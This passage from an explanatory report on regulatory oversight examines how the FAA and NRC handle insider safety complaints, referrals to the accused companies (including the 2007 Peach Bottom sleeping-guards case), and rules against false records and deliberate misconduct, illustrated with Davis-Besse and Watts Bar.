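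NASA receives the reports, which helps because it does not regulate pilots. An older FAA circular describes a form with a tear-off strip that identifies the reporter. NASA removes the strip, stamps the time on it and mails it back as a receipt. It passes urgent safety information to the FAA only after removing anything that identifies the reporter. NASA also refers reports about crimes and accidents, but it leaves the identifying details in those.

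The FAA has a similar program for its own safety staff. According to Stevens, in *FAA Launches Voluntary Reporting Program for Safety Office*, a review team draws on subject-matter experts to evaluate each issue, recommends a correction and tracks its progress. Voluntary reporting can therefore be used to fix individual problems as well as to collect data.

These programs mainly suit people willing to describe their own honest mistakes. A worker who says a manager ordered a false record is accusing someone else, and someone has to investigate the manager. Leniency for inadvertent violations would not cover people who knowingly recorded a skipped test as complete, as workers on the Boeing 787 did. A regulator that relied only on voluntary reports would learn much less about deception than about error.

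The FAA sometimes lets companies resolve issues raised in insider complaints through its voluntary disclosure program, which allows them to report and correct their own violations. In January 2022, a records worker at a repair station alleged that the company had fired them for reporting inaccurate maintenance records and a supervisor's drug use. The FAA let the operator resolve the reported issues through the program.

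### What happened to 728 complaints

In late 2024, The Seattle Times tallied the FAA's reports to Congress and found that the agency had received 728 safety complaints from 2020 through 2023. The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation dismissed nearly 40% of them before fact-finding, and 8.5%, or about 62, led to a finding that someone had violated the rules. Malone, in *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*, concluded that the system was overwhelmed and produced poor results for the people who used it.

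The complaints came from the whole industry and from FAA employees. In fiscal 2022, only 10 of the 70 complaints that went to investigation came from people in manufacturing of any kind, though some later coverage tied all the complaints to Boeing. The total leaves out almost everything that went straight to the hotline. The FAA received an average of about 180 of the counted complaints a year, compared with more than 5,500 hotline referrals in fiscal 2022. Many of those referrals came from members of the public, but they would also include a factory worker's anonymous report of a defect.

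The 8.5% figure also depends on what one divides by. The FAA found 15 violations among the complaints of fiscal 2022, which gives three quite different rates:

| Violations as a share of | Complaints | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the office received | 154 | 10% |
| Complaints referred for investigation | 70 | 21% |
| Investigations with a result | 38 | 39% |

The gap between the last two rows comes from 32 cases that were still under investigation or review when the FAA reported to Congress. Malone's rate appears to use the same denominator as the first row, and he does not explain how he treated open cases. If he used the results in each annual report without updating them, some of the complaints he describes as ending without a violation were still open when the report came out. The number of violations can also be overcounted. The four disclosures about FAA officials and a passenger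 airline count as four violations in the fiscal 2022 report, but their nearly identical descriptions suggest that they concern a single matter.

The FAA disputed parts of the Times article, according to Walsh in *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*. It said that it investigates more complaints than the Times claimed and that the Office of Audit and Evaluation is more independent than the article portrayed. Walsh gives no alternative figures. The FAA might have been thinking of complaints that the office sends to the hotline, which other parts of the agency can still investigate. But in fiscal 2022 the office dropped 32% of complaints outright, and the share is 55% if hotline referrals are included. The Times figure of nearly 40% is closer to the first number, so it probably excludes most hotline referrals.

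Like the NRC's rate, these rates don't show how often the agency rejects valid complaints. Malone reports that since 2020 the FAA had closed investigations into unqualified workers doing safety-critical work and into missing documentation. Investigators suspect that similar problems contributed to a 737 MAX accident in January 2024. The similarity is a good reason to look at those cases again, though it doesn't prove that the FAA missed a warning about that aircraft.

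The FAA's statistics also leave out retaliation. In December 2021, a flight attendant told the FAA that an airline had suspended and then fired them for submitting a report under its fatigue program. The FAA found no violation of its rules, and the case would stay in its statistics as no violation even if the flight attendant won a retaliation complaint at OSHA.

### Why the NRC's rate is not comparable

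The NRC's and FAA's substantiation rates aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The NRC substantiated 18% of reactor concerns in 2024 and 26% in 2023, two or three times the FAA's rate. But the NRC can substantiate a concern when the facts are right even if nobody broke a rule, as when workers are afraid to speak up, while the FAA's annual report counts violations. The FAA's hotline investigators record separately whether an allegation was true and whether anyone broke a rule, so the FAA could probably calculate a rate closer to the NRC's for hotline reports.

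The two agencies' complaints also differ. The NRC's include reports from licensees' managers, who often have better evidence than a lone worker. The FAA's include its own employees' disclosures of misconduct within the agency, which the NRC's program doesn't cover. When a complaint has several parts, the FAA lists one overall result, whereas the NRC makes a finding on each concern.

A fair comparison would sample similar complaints made to both agencies, such as reports of falsified test records, apply the same definition of a valid complaint to all of them, and allow enough time for every investigation to finish.

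### Reports after the door-plug blowout

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX flying out of Portland, Oregon. From that day through May, the FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg News' *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). That is more than 25 times the previous year's monthly rate. If the FAA counted these reports the same way as the disclosures in its annual reports, it received nearly as many about Boeing alone in five months as it did about the whole industry in fiscal 2022.

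The 11 reports in 2023 were a poor guide to how much Boeing's employees knew, since its factories are unlikely to have become 25 times more dangerous in January 2024. After the accident, Boeing asked its employees to report concerns to the FAA or through Speak Up, its internal reporting program. FAA administrator Mike Whitaker later said he had ensured that every Boeing employee received information about the FAA's hotline, according to Fox Business' *One year after Boeing's door plug crisis, more work is needed*. Reports to Speak Up also rose by 500% in early 2024, according to Fox Business' *Boeing employees' safety, quality concerns surge dramatically in wake of incidents*. Some workers probably reported problems they had known about for years, because they had now learned where to report them or now expected someone to listen.

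More reports help only if the FAA can investigate them, and the published figures do not yet show whether it did. In June 2026, the latest whistleblower report listed on the FAA's *Reports to Congress* page covered fiscal 2023, which ended three months before the Alaska Airlines door-plug blowout of January 2024.

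## Sending an allegation back to the company it concerns

When a worker reports a problem at a nuclear plant to the NRC, the agency's policy is to ask the plant's owner to investigate when possible. This may surprise workers who went to the NRC because the owner had ignored them. The FAA normally has its own staff investigate first, but it sometimes lets a company handle a worker's report.

### Why the NRC asks the accused company

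Under the NRC's allegation directive, staff should send the licensee a request for information (RFI) "whenever possible and appropriate". The licensee has the first responsibility for the safety of its plant, and it controls most of the evidence an investigator would want. Its staff can open a locked room, pull a work order or question a whole shift the same afternoon. The NRC adds in the directive that it learns from the reply how the licensee treats its employees' concerns, and that the licensee learns something about its own safety culture.

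An RFI suits some allegations well. If the valve technician had also reported expired seals in the plant's storeroom, the plant could have counted them in a day, and an NRC inspector could later have checked the count against the shelves. The request would have revealed little about who had called, because anyone who used the storeroom could have read the dates. An RFI is much less suitable for her main complaint about the falsified test record.

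### When the NRC should not ask

Staff generally do not consider an RFI if any of these conditions applies:

- The NRC cannot give the company enough detail without exposing the alleger, unless the alleger has no objection and understands the risk.
- The company could use what it learns to compromise an investigation or inspection.
- The allegation is against senior managers or the people who would normally receive the RFI, so an independent evaluation is unlikely.
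- The information came from another federal or state agency that does not want the company to have it.

Even if nothing rules out sending the allegation to the company, the Allegation Review Board should consider what the alleger thinks of sending it, the plant's history of allegations, how well the company answered earlier requests for information, and whether an inspection would work better. Staff should also make all reasonable efforts to tell the alleger before they send the request.

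None of the four conditions applies when there is an overriding safety issue. In that case, staff normally put the request to the company verbally and confirm it in writing. They try to inform the alleger but do not wait for an answer. A confidential source normally gets a chance to object, but staff can go ahead anyway. As a result, allegations about the most serious dangers may go straight to the managers accused in them. The argument for this is that the plant's staff can make equipment safe long before anyone has worked out who was at fault.

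The board can also send an RFI in a case of suspected wrongdoing, as long as it asks only for related information, such as the plant's procedures or personnel records. Before doing so, it should typically try to get more information from the alleger, an inspection or the NRC's investigators.

### What the company has to answer

In the letter, the NRC describes the concern and asks for a written report. It also asks the company to call before starting, so that both sides agree on what the allegation covers. The company should explain

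- how its reviewers are independent and qualified,
- how it decided how many people to interview, and what it asked them,
- why any sample of documents or equipment was large enough.

The company should also report any possible violations it finds, and a false reply can bring separate penalties. The NRC does not put the letter on its public docket, so outsiders normally can't see what the agency asked.

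NRC staff review the company's reply and should verify some of it by other means. They can inspect the plant, check that the procedures and calculations the company cites exist and apply, or look at recent inspection results in the same area. They can also ask the company follow-up questions, but this is weak verification because the answers come from the same company. If the company's evaluation was not thorough, staff can request a supplement or take over the evaluation.

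### Peach Bottom, March to August 2007

Many of these requirements come from a case in which the NRC accepted a company's reply that turned out to be wrong. Exelon owned the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a contractor, Wackenhut, guarded it. In late March 2007, the plant's resident inspectors received a letter from a former Wackenhut security manager. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that later took up the case, named him as John Jasinski (POGO 2008).

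Jasinski wrote on behalf of guards who were afraid to complain. He said that overtime and 12-hour shifts had exhausted them, and that they napped for 10 to 15 minutes or longer and woke one another to answer radio checks. He believed that Exelon and the NRC already knew and did not want to catch anyone. He asked the NRC not to contact him and not to tell Exelon or Wackenhut that the letter existed. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, which later investigated how the agency handled the letter, he also recommended watching the guards covertly with cameras in the guard towers and "personnel staging areas".

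The board at the NRC's Region I office, which oversees Peach Bottom, met on March 29 and April 11 and saw no immediate safety issue. The NRC had not substantiated earlier complaints about tired and sleeping guards at the plant, or any of the ten concerns on other subjects that Jasinski had raised in 2005. The engineer who reviewed the history also thought Jasinski contradicted himself, because he had written both that guards saw colleagues asleep in the towers and that the sleepers reclined or lay on the floor out of sight. Nobody called Jasinski to ask about this. He told the inspector general that he could have named guards who would have confirmed his account.

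On April 30, Region I wrote to Exelon asking it to evaluate three concerns: that guards were sleeping in the towers "and other areas", that they feared retaliation from Exelon's management, and that managers knew about the sleeping but were not dealing with it properly. The letter did not mention the staging areas or the arrangement for answering radio checks. The NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) suggests that Region I left out details to protect Jasinski and the guards who had talked to him. The same day, four NRC inspectors began a week-long security inspection at the plant. They visited three towers, but nobody had asked them to look for sleeping guards.

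Exelon replied on May 30 that it could not substantiate any of the concerns. Two investigators from its corporate organization, who did not report to the plant's managers, had interviewed five Exelon managers and nine guards. They concentrated on the towers and never visited the ready room (Jasinski's "staging area"), where guards wait when they are not on patrol or at a post. Exelon checked whether managers were ignoring sleeping guards by asking the five managers, who all said that the company took such incidents very seriously.

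An NRC security inspector recommended closing the allegation the next day, although he doubted that supervisors could catch a guard asleep in a tower. He called the plant on June 11 to ask about the radio checks and was satisfied with the answer. Region I closed the allegation as unsubstantiated on August 22. The closing memo, *Closure of Allegation File Regarding Peach Bottom* (Krohn, 2007), summarized Exelon's measures against fatigue, including the ready room, where guards could supposedly help one another stay alert.

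Region I never asked Exelon how it had chosen the nine guards, or how supervisors made random observations of towers that the region's own staff thought nobody could approach unnoticed. The security inspector told the inspector general that the NRC lacked the resources to routinely verify replies like Exelon's. A branch chief said he did not question a licensee's integrity unless he had a reason to.

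### The video

Before the NRC closed the file, a guard named Kerry Beal had filmed colleagues who appeared to be asleep or otherwise inattentive in the ready room. He filmed them on March 12, June 9, June 20 and August 10, according to an inspection report that the NRC (2008) sent to the Senate. The last three dates fall between Exelon's reply and the closing memo. POGO wrote that the NRC's failure to investigate Jasinski's letter drove Beal to film. He filmed the first clip eight days before the letter was postmarked, so that failure cannot explain why he started, but it may explain why he continued.

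On September 10, a reporter from WCBS, a New York television station, told the NRC he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom. He would not give details. The Region I board met the same day, decided this was a potentially significant safety issue, and had staff alert Exelon. Jasinski's letter had contained more information, but the same office had decided it raised no immediate safety issue. The inspector general called the two assessments inconsistent.

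The video aired on national television, and the NRC sent a special inspection team. The inspectors found that ten guards had been inattentive, all from one of the plant's four security teams. Exelon had not interviewed anyone from that team because its members were off duty when Exelon's investigators came. The ready room had been locked, and a file cabinet blocked the view from outside, so supervisors could not check on the guards unannounced. The inspectors judged that the plant's security had not suffered significantly, partly because guards in the ready room had no surveillance duties and carried two communication devices.

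Exelon ended its contract with Wackenhut and hired its own guards. The NRC also fined Exelon $65,000. Speaking for POGO, Peter Stockton said the fine was no deterrent for a company that made $2.7 billion in 2008 (*Peter Stockton's Comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference Seminar*).

### Whether the NRC should have referred the case

In *Statement of NRC Chairman Dale E. Klein at Peach Bottom*, Klein (2008) conceded that "The NRC missed it. The plant missed it." But officials disagreed about whether the referral had broken the NRC's own rules, which already excluded allegations against a licensee's management from referral. The inspector general found that the referral had broken the rules, because Jasinski accused Exelon's managers of ignoring the problem and making guards afraid to report it.

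The NRC's Agency Allegation Advisor, who ran the allegation program, concluded that the referral complied with the rules. She reasoned partly that sleeping guards were an overriding safety issue, so the NRC could ask Exelon about them regardless of whom Jasinski had accused. That is hard to reconcile with Region I's actions, since it decided twice that there was no immediate safety issue and took 34 days to send the letter. Her better argument was that the letter went to senior executives far removed from the guards, although Jasinski's complaint about Exelon's management did not clearly exclude them.

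The NRC review doubted that a different approach would have caught the guards, and some evidence supports that doubt. The special inspection team carried out 38 interviews after the video surfaced, and none of the filmed guards it interviewed admitted to being inattentive or to seeing anyone else inattentive. Exelon would probably have learned little by interviewing more guards in May.

However, this is mainly evidence that interviews were the wrong method. Jasinski had warned that guards kept quiet when questioned, so he recommended watching them instead. The NRC objected that covert surveillance could startle armed guards and endanger its inspectors. In its review, the agency also doubted that ordinary inspection would have worked, given the layout of the ready room. But any visitor could have noticed that supervisors could not see into the room, and that alone would have been a reason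 to doubt Exelon's reply.

The NRC review called the areas outside the towers that Jasinski mentioned in his letter "unspecified", which makes the omission from the referral letter look like his fault, but the inspector general pointed out that he had suggested monitoring the staging areas. An Exelon investigator said that the company might have approached the case differently with more detail from the NRC, and that it had asked the agency for more detail in the past.

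### What the NRC changed

The NRC issued interim guidance after the case and discussed it at a public meeting in February 2009. The NRC incorporated that guidance into its allegation directive in November 2010. The main changes, as the NRC (2009) presented them at the meeting, correspond closely to what went wrong:

| At Peach Bottom | Under the new guidance |
|---|---|
| The NRC honored Jasinski's request not to contact him | Staff contact allegers who gave contact details, even if they asked for no further contact |
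| Region I's letter left out the suggestion to monitor the staging areas and the arrangement for radio checks | The company calls the NRC at the start to agree on the scope |
| Exelon interviewed nine guards, none from the filmed team | The company justifies the number and mix of people it interviews and supplies its questions |
| The NRC checked the reply with one phone call | Staff use a checklist and independently verify parts of the reply |
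| The closing memo mostly repeated Exelon's answers | Closing documents separate the allegation, the company's evaluation and the NRC's conclusion |

The review team also recommended that the NRC consider briefing inspectors on open allegations before they visit a plant, and the directive now includes this.

The improvement in verification depends on how staff use the rules. Under the current directive, staff can verify a company's reply by asking it follow-up questions, so the June 2007 phone call about radio checks could still count as verification. The requirement to justify interviews is stricter. Under it, Exelon would have had to explain why it had interviewed nobody from one of the four teams, and the NRC could have told it to wait until that team was back on duty.

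### The conflict of interest

POGO wanted the NRC to go further. The version of the directive in force in 2007 told staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to licensees, and POGO asked the agency to change "many" to "few". It accepted that the company has to be involved when there is an immediate danger, and that its proposal would require more NRC staff. Its main reasons were that

- people who go to the NRC want the regulator to act, often because they have already tried the company or fear retaliation,
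- a company that investigates its own management's failures has a conflict of interest,
- the NRC can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath, and a company can't,
- the NRC can largely avoid exposing allegers to their employers if it does the investigating itself.

At the 2009 meeting, the NRC told participants that it had affirmed the use of RFIs and made the decision about when to send them more formal. Region I managers had defended the practice to the inspector general by saying that the NRC cannot review everything a licensee does and has to rely on licensees to address problems. The current wording, "whenever possible and appropriate", is slightly more cautious than the old wording but still favors asking the company.

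POGO is right that there is a conflict of interest, and the NRC's safeguards only reduce it. Exelon's investigators were independent of the plant but still worked for Exelon. But POGO went too far in claiming that the NRC would learn nothing about security incidents as long as it relied on licensees to investigate themselves. A Region I director told the inspector general that licensees had sometimes confirmed that their guards were inattentive.

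The argument about identity may be the hardest for the NRC to answer. The more detail the NRC gives a company about an allegation, the better the company can investigate, but the easier it becomes to identify the alleger. At Peach Bottom, the NRC removed details, and Exelon looked in the wrong place. NRC inspectors could have read the whole letter without anyone at Exelon seeing it. An inspection can also hint at who complained, but inspectors, unlike someone writing to the company, can hide their purpose among routine checks.

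The NRC's 2026 cut of 38% in baseline inspection hours will probably make POGO's advice harder to follow, because inspectors will have less time during routine inspections to check allegations discreetly.

### How often the NRC refers allegations

The NRC's public monthly figures do not include the share of allegations it sends to licensees. The six categories on its *Statistics on Allegations* page cover matters such as an allegation's source, whether it is still open and whether the NRC substantiated it, but none counts RFIs.

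The NRC's review of Peach Bottom provides one of the few figures on how critically the agency reads licensees' replies. In 2007, Region I's Allegation Review Board met about 350 times, and the region formally asked licensees to supplement their replies five times. We can't tell whether five is a lot without knowing how many replies the region received. The number might be low because the replies were good or because staff accepted them too easily, as they did at Peach Bottom.

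Comparing outcomes would be more useful. If companies confirmed far fewer allegations than NRC inspectors did in similar cases, that would support POGO's concern about conflicts of interest. The NRC could make this comparison from its own files, though it would have to account for its practice of keeping the most sensitive cases for itself.

### How the FAA involves the company

Unlike the NRC, the FAA normally has its own offices investigate complaints. In AIR21 cases, FAA inspectors also don't tell the company that a worker has complained, which a letter like the NRC's would reveal.

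The company can still end up handling the matter. In the January 2022 case involving a repair station's records worker, the FAA let the operator use the voluntary disclosure program, which left the correction, and perhaps some of the fact-finding, to the company the worker had accused. The program makes sense for a company that finds and reports its own violation. It is harder to justify once a worker has told the regulator, because the company then has less to volunteer and a reason to describe the problem as narrowly as it can.

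Companies also do much of the physical checking after a problem becomes known. After the skipped 787 tests were discovered, the FAA investigated the records, while Boeing reinspected the aircraft. Like the operator of a nuclear plant, Boeing had the equipment and the people who understood it.

Delegated authority complicates this because the FAA may consult the company even when it thinks it is consulting its own representative. Suppose a worker alleges that a manufacturer tested a wing part incorrectly. The engineer who found on the FAA's behalf that the part complied with the rules may work for the manufacturer. If FAA staff ask that engineer whether the test was valid, they are asking a company employee whose own judgment is in dispute. To avoid this, they would have to examine the test data themselves, which takes the time and expertise that the FAA saves by delegating.

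Sometimes the engineer with delegated authority makes the complaint, as in the November 2021 case in which an employee reported interference with work for the FAA. Sending such a complaint back to the manufacturer could deliver it to the managers accused of interfering. Under the NRC's rules, the agency would have a reason not to send a request if the people who would normally receive it were the ones accused.

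## Rules against false information and deliberate misconduct

Asking a company to investigate itself works better when the regulator can penalize it for a false answer. One NRC rule requires companies to give the agency accurate information, and another lets the agency punish individuals who lie or knowingly cause a violation.

### The accuracy rule

The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (section 50.9 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations) applies to anyone who holds or seeks a reactor license. It requires whatever they tell the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to records that the law, the NRC or the license requires them to keep. In the invented valve case, the plant would break this rule by keeping a false record of a required October test, even if it never sent the record to the NRC.

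The text does not require intent, so an honest mistake can be a violation. It does not define "material", but in a 1976 decision about the North Anna plant in Virginia, the Commission held that a statement is material if it could influence a reasonable agency expert, and that leaving something out can be as misleading as a false statement. A misspelled name normally would not meet that standard, but a wrong date on a valve test could if it hid a missed deadline.

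Section 50.9 also requires licensees to report some information without being asked. A licensee that identifies information as having significant implications for public health, safety or security must tell the NRC within two working days, unless another reporting rule already covers it. But a licensee that fails to report information violates this requirement only if it had itself identified the information as significant.

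### The deliberate misconduct rule

Section 50.5 covers individuals as well as companies. It applies to licensees, their employees, and contractors and suppliers who knowingly provide goods or services for licensed work. Under the text in the eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct*, the government's online edition of the rule, none of them may

- deliberately do something that puts a licensee in violation, or would have if nobody had caught it,
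- deliberately submit information that they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC.

A worker can break the NRC's rules by lying to an employer, because the ban on false information covers what people submit to a licensee or contractor as well as to the NRC. Workers can also commit deliberate misconduct without knowing which federal rule they are breaking. For example, a technician does so by knowingly ignoring a company procedure if this puts the plant in violation.

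The NRC adopted its deliberate misconduct rule in 1991 to deal with people who held no license of their own. Until then, a plant could fire someone for willful misconduct, and that person could take another nuclear job without the new employer or the NRC finding out. According to the NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014), the 1990 draft covered all willful violations, including those through careless disregard, meaning reckless or callous indifference to one's responsibilities or to the consequences. Commenters objected that this would discourage people from working in the industry, and the final rule kept only deliberate misconduct.

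Someone can also avoid learning an inconvenient fact. Courts call this deliberate ignorance, and the Supreme Court requires proof that the person believed the fact was probably true and took deliberate steps not to find out. The NRC proposed adding deliberate ignorance to its rule in 2014. It dropped the idea a year later, explaining in *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) that the standard was subjective and hard to apply.

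| What the worker who signed the valve record was thinking | The plant | A worker without an NRC license |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly believed that someone had done the test | Can violate the accuracy rule | Has not violated section 50.5 |
| Did not care whether anyone had done it (careless disregard) | Willful violation | Has not violated section 50.5 |
| Suspected that nobody had and avoided finding out (deliberate ignorance) | Probably a willful violation, as careless disregard | Has not violated section 50.5 |
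| Knew that nobody had | Willful violation | Has violated section 50.5 |

Reactor operators hold their own NRC licenses, which gives the agency another way to sanction them.

### From an allegation to a penalty

If the Allegation Review Board sends the falsified valve record to the Office of Investigations, federal criminal investigators interview witnesses, collect documents and decide whether the evidence supports the allegation. If it does, the office informs the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. Knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

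The NRC can act whether or not there is a prosecution. Before deciding a serious case, it usually offers the company or individual a predecisional enforcement conference, where they can dispute the facts and describe what they have fixed. They may also be able to choose mediation. The NRC can then issue a notice of violation, propose a fine, order changes to a license, or ban a person from the industry.

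The penalty depends partly on the violation's severity level, which ranges from IV (minor) to I (most significant). Levels I to III lead to escalated enforcement, which means a notice of violation and possibly a fine. The NRC instead rates most reactor violations by color, from green to red, based on their safety significance, but it always assigns willful ones a severity level, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

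Since 1982, the NRC has been able to raise a violation's severity level if it was willful. Failing to test a valve that has a working backup might normally be a level IV violation, but if someone falsified the test record, the NRC could raise it to level III and consider a fine. The higher level makes sense because a falsified record casts doubt on every other record the same person signed.

A ban can take effect before the person gets a hearing if the violation was willful or public health, safety or interest requires it. The person can ask a presiding officer to suspend the ban, and the officer generally has to rule within 15 days. The NRC's staff must show "adequate evidence" for immediate action, which is less than they would need to win the case.

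In the Quad Cities case, a senior operator falsely blamed broken hoses for a water leak. The NRC identified six apparent violations and held a mediation session with the company in June 2025. On July 16, it issued an order that made the company's promised corrections binding, and it agreed not to cite the violations or impose a fine. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* describes what is almost certainly the same case without naming the plant, and adds that two former licensed operators received notices of violation. The settlement may have led to more improvements than a fine would have, but the company paid no penalty for a false account that had misled NRC inspectors.

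Criminal cases can take much longer. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024* follows two of them:

- **Mistras Services.** Two people created false calibration certificates for testing equipment. The NRC referred the case to the Justice Department in August 2022, and both pleaded guilty in October 2023. In January 2024, one received a five-year ban from NRC-licensed work and the other a two-year ban.
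- **A licensee in Hawaii.** The NRC referred this case in July 2019. A grand jury indicted the defendant in November 2021, and the defendant pleaded guilty in September 2024. The sentence, in January 2025, was two years of probation, including six months of home confinement. The license application had contained false information about the company's radiation safety officer, and the NRC revoked the license, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Office of Investigations FY 2024 Annual Report Shows Whistleblower Allegations*.

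### Davis-Besse

In August 2001, the NRC asked reactor operators about possible cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to keep operating until a planned refueling in 2002. Its account to the NRC made its past inspections look more thorough than they had been. The NRC had considered a shutdown by the end of December, but agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water.

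In April 2005, the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine, the largest in its history, for both the unsafe operation of the plant and the inaccurate information. In January 2006, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

The cases against individuals were less straightforward. On January 4, 2006, the NRC banned David Geisen, an engineering manager, for five years, effective immediately, for helping to submit information that it said he knew was false. A jury later convicted him of making false statements, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. But the NRC's licensing board ruled in his favor in August 2009, more than three and a half years after the ban began, and the Commission affirmed that ruling in 2010.

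This is surprising because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while the NRC only had to show that its charge was more likely true than not. It happened because the judge had allowed the jury to convict Geisen either for knowing that the statements were false or for deliberately avoiding the truth, and the jury did not specify which. Only actual knowledge violated the NRC's rule, so the agency could not rely on the verdict and had to prove its case separately. This result led the NRC to propose adding deliberate ignorance to its rule. Because it abandoned the proposal, a court could still convict someone whom the NRC would clear on the same facts.

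No whistleblower exposed the cavity, even though employees had seen the boric acid on the lid and recorded it in inspection videos and maintenance documents. The videos and documents later became evidence against the company's account. One engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, said he had pushed for the lid to be cleaned and FirstEnergy had fired him for raising concerns. The NRC banned him for five years, and a jury convicted him in 2008 for his part in the false statements. A jury acquitted a third defendant, a contractor. Siemaszko's case shows why investigators need to assess an insider's warnings separately from the insider's own conduct, since raising a concern does not excuse signing a false statement about it later.

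### Watts Bar

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, runs the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee. During a reactor restart in November 2015, the water level rose unexpectedly in the pressurizer, the tank that controls pressure in the reactor's cooling system. The NRC concluded that TVA had not followed its procedures and had later given the agency incomplete and inaccurate information about the event. In November 2020, the NRC proposed a fine of $903,471 and cited individual employees.

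Insiders played a larger part here than at Davis-Besse. Operators told the NRC that managers outside the control room were pressuring them, and in March 2016 the agency wrote to TVA about a chilled work environment in the operations department. A written log of the restart could show when the water rose, but probably not that operators had felt unable to stop.

### How often the NRC penalizes willful violations

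Fines as large as these are rare. In 2025, the NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions against companies and individuals, down from 73 in 2024. Only 12 included a proposed fine, and two of those involved willfulness. The fines totaled $203,400, an average of about $17,000, and none was against a reactor licensee. The proposed TVA fine was more than four times that total. In 2024, the NRC proposed 14 fines totaling $188,000, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report Calendar Year 2024*.

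The NRC considers it a good sign that most escalated cases end without a fine, because it takes this to mean that companies are finding and correcting their own violations. Forgoing fines is reasonable for honest mistakes, since companies that expect a fine have less reason to report them. The case for it is weaker for falsification, where the company or its employees have tried to hide the problem. However, the totals for fines understate what the NRC does about willful violations, because they don't count bans, which can end a person's career in the industry.

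The Office of Investigations opened 90 cases in fiscal 2025, of which 34 were short inquiries to help other NRC staff. The other 56 were full investigations:

| Subject of new investigations | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Material false statements | 7 | 11 |
| Retaliation | 19 | 23 |
| Other violations | 26 | 22 |

The office closed 62 investigations in fiscal 2025, all within 12 months. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) points out that the office's report no longer gives the number in which it substantiated wrongdoing. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often investigators find that someone broke the rules on purpose.

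The NRC has kept its maximum fine for 2026 at $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026), a summary by a regulatory news aggregator. The Commission has changed how inspectors screen their findings at reactors. Recent headlines in Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*, a law firm's blog on nuclear regulation, mention that change and the NRC's reorganization but no new version of the Enforcement Policy, which sets severity levels and fines. The new screening should matter less for willful violations, since the NRC doesn't use the color system to decide how to punish them.

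### Aviation's rules

The FAA prohibits fraudulent or intentionally false entries in the maintenance records that show an aircraft complies with its rules. Similar prohibitions cover what manufacturers submit to get a design approved. The FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate of someone who breaks these rules, so a mechanic can lose the right to do the job. In *Hart v. McLucas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that an entry is intentionally false only if it is untrue, concerns a material fact, and was made by someone who knew it was untrue.

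The NRC's accuracy rule is therefore easier to enforce against a company. If a Boeing worker recorded a 787 test as complete by mistake, the entry would not be intentionally false, although Boeing might have broken other rules by not doing the test. A nuclear plant with the same kind of error in its records could violate section 50.9 even if nobody lied.

Aviation has a stronger rule about what manufacturers must disclose without being asked. In December 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required makers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs. This includes how any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots works and how it can fail. The fraud prosecution of Boeing centered on information about such a system.

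Unlike section 50.9, the aviation law names some kinds of information in advance, so a manufacturer cannot withhold them on the ground that nobody there thought they mattered. But Congress and the FAA have to anticipate what belongs on the list, and many dangers are obvious only after an accident.

### What an insider's document can prove

Suppose the valve technician gives the NRC a work order showing that the October test never started. The plant has a duty to keep accurate records, so the contradiction between the work order and the test record is itself evidence of a violation. The NRC must show that the test record is false and material, but it need not prove that the valve is broken or that anyone meant to deceive. Without that duty, the plant could admit that the records disagree, correct them and face no penalty for the false one.

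A document also makes the case depend much less on the technician's memory of the day and her relationship with her supervisor. If the document is part of the plant's normal files, an inspector can ask for it along with other work orders during a routine visit, and the NRC may never need to reveal that she provided a copy.

Investigators still need to find out why two documents differ. At the Columbia nuclear plant in Washington State, someone alleged that a technician had changed a radiation survey to avoid the stricter controls required in highly radioactive areas. The Office of Investigations interviewed witnesses and found that the two versions differed because the technician had properly corrected an earlier survey.

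The accuracy rule is much harder to apply to opinions. When Exelon told the NRC in 2007 that it could not substantiate the allegation that guards were sleeping at Peach Bottom, it was accurately reporting the conclusion of a poor investigation. An insider could have proved that guards were sleeping without proving that Exelon's statement was false. To show a violation, the NRC would have needed to find a false or misleading factual claim in the reply, such as the wrong number of interviews. An engineer's judgment that a part is safe is hard to challenge for the same reason, unless the engineer misstated the data or privately believed something else.

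Omissions are difficult to police when nobody has asked a question. A company has to volunteer information only once it has identified the information as significant, which gives it some incentive not to study a worrying result too closely. But if a manager wrote in an internal email on Monday that a defect could endanger the public, and the company still had not told the NRC by Friday, the email would be strong evidence that the company had identified the problem and missed the two-day deadline.

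Documents are least useful for proving what an individual knew. In one case in the fiscal 2025 report, trainee reactor operators were alleged to have deliberately signed for watches (supervised shifts) they had not completed. Investigators found widespread misunderstanding of the requirements and too little evidence of wrongdoing. A signed training record could show that a trainee had claimed credit for a watch, but not whether the trainee knew the watch did not count.

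## Retaliation cases and the agencies that share them

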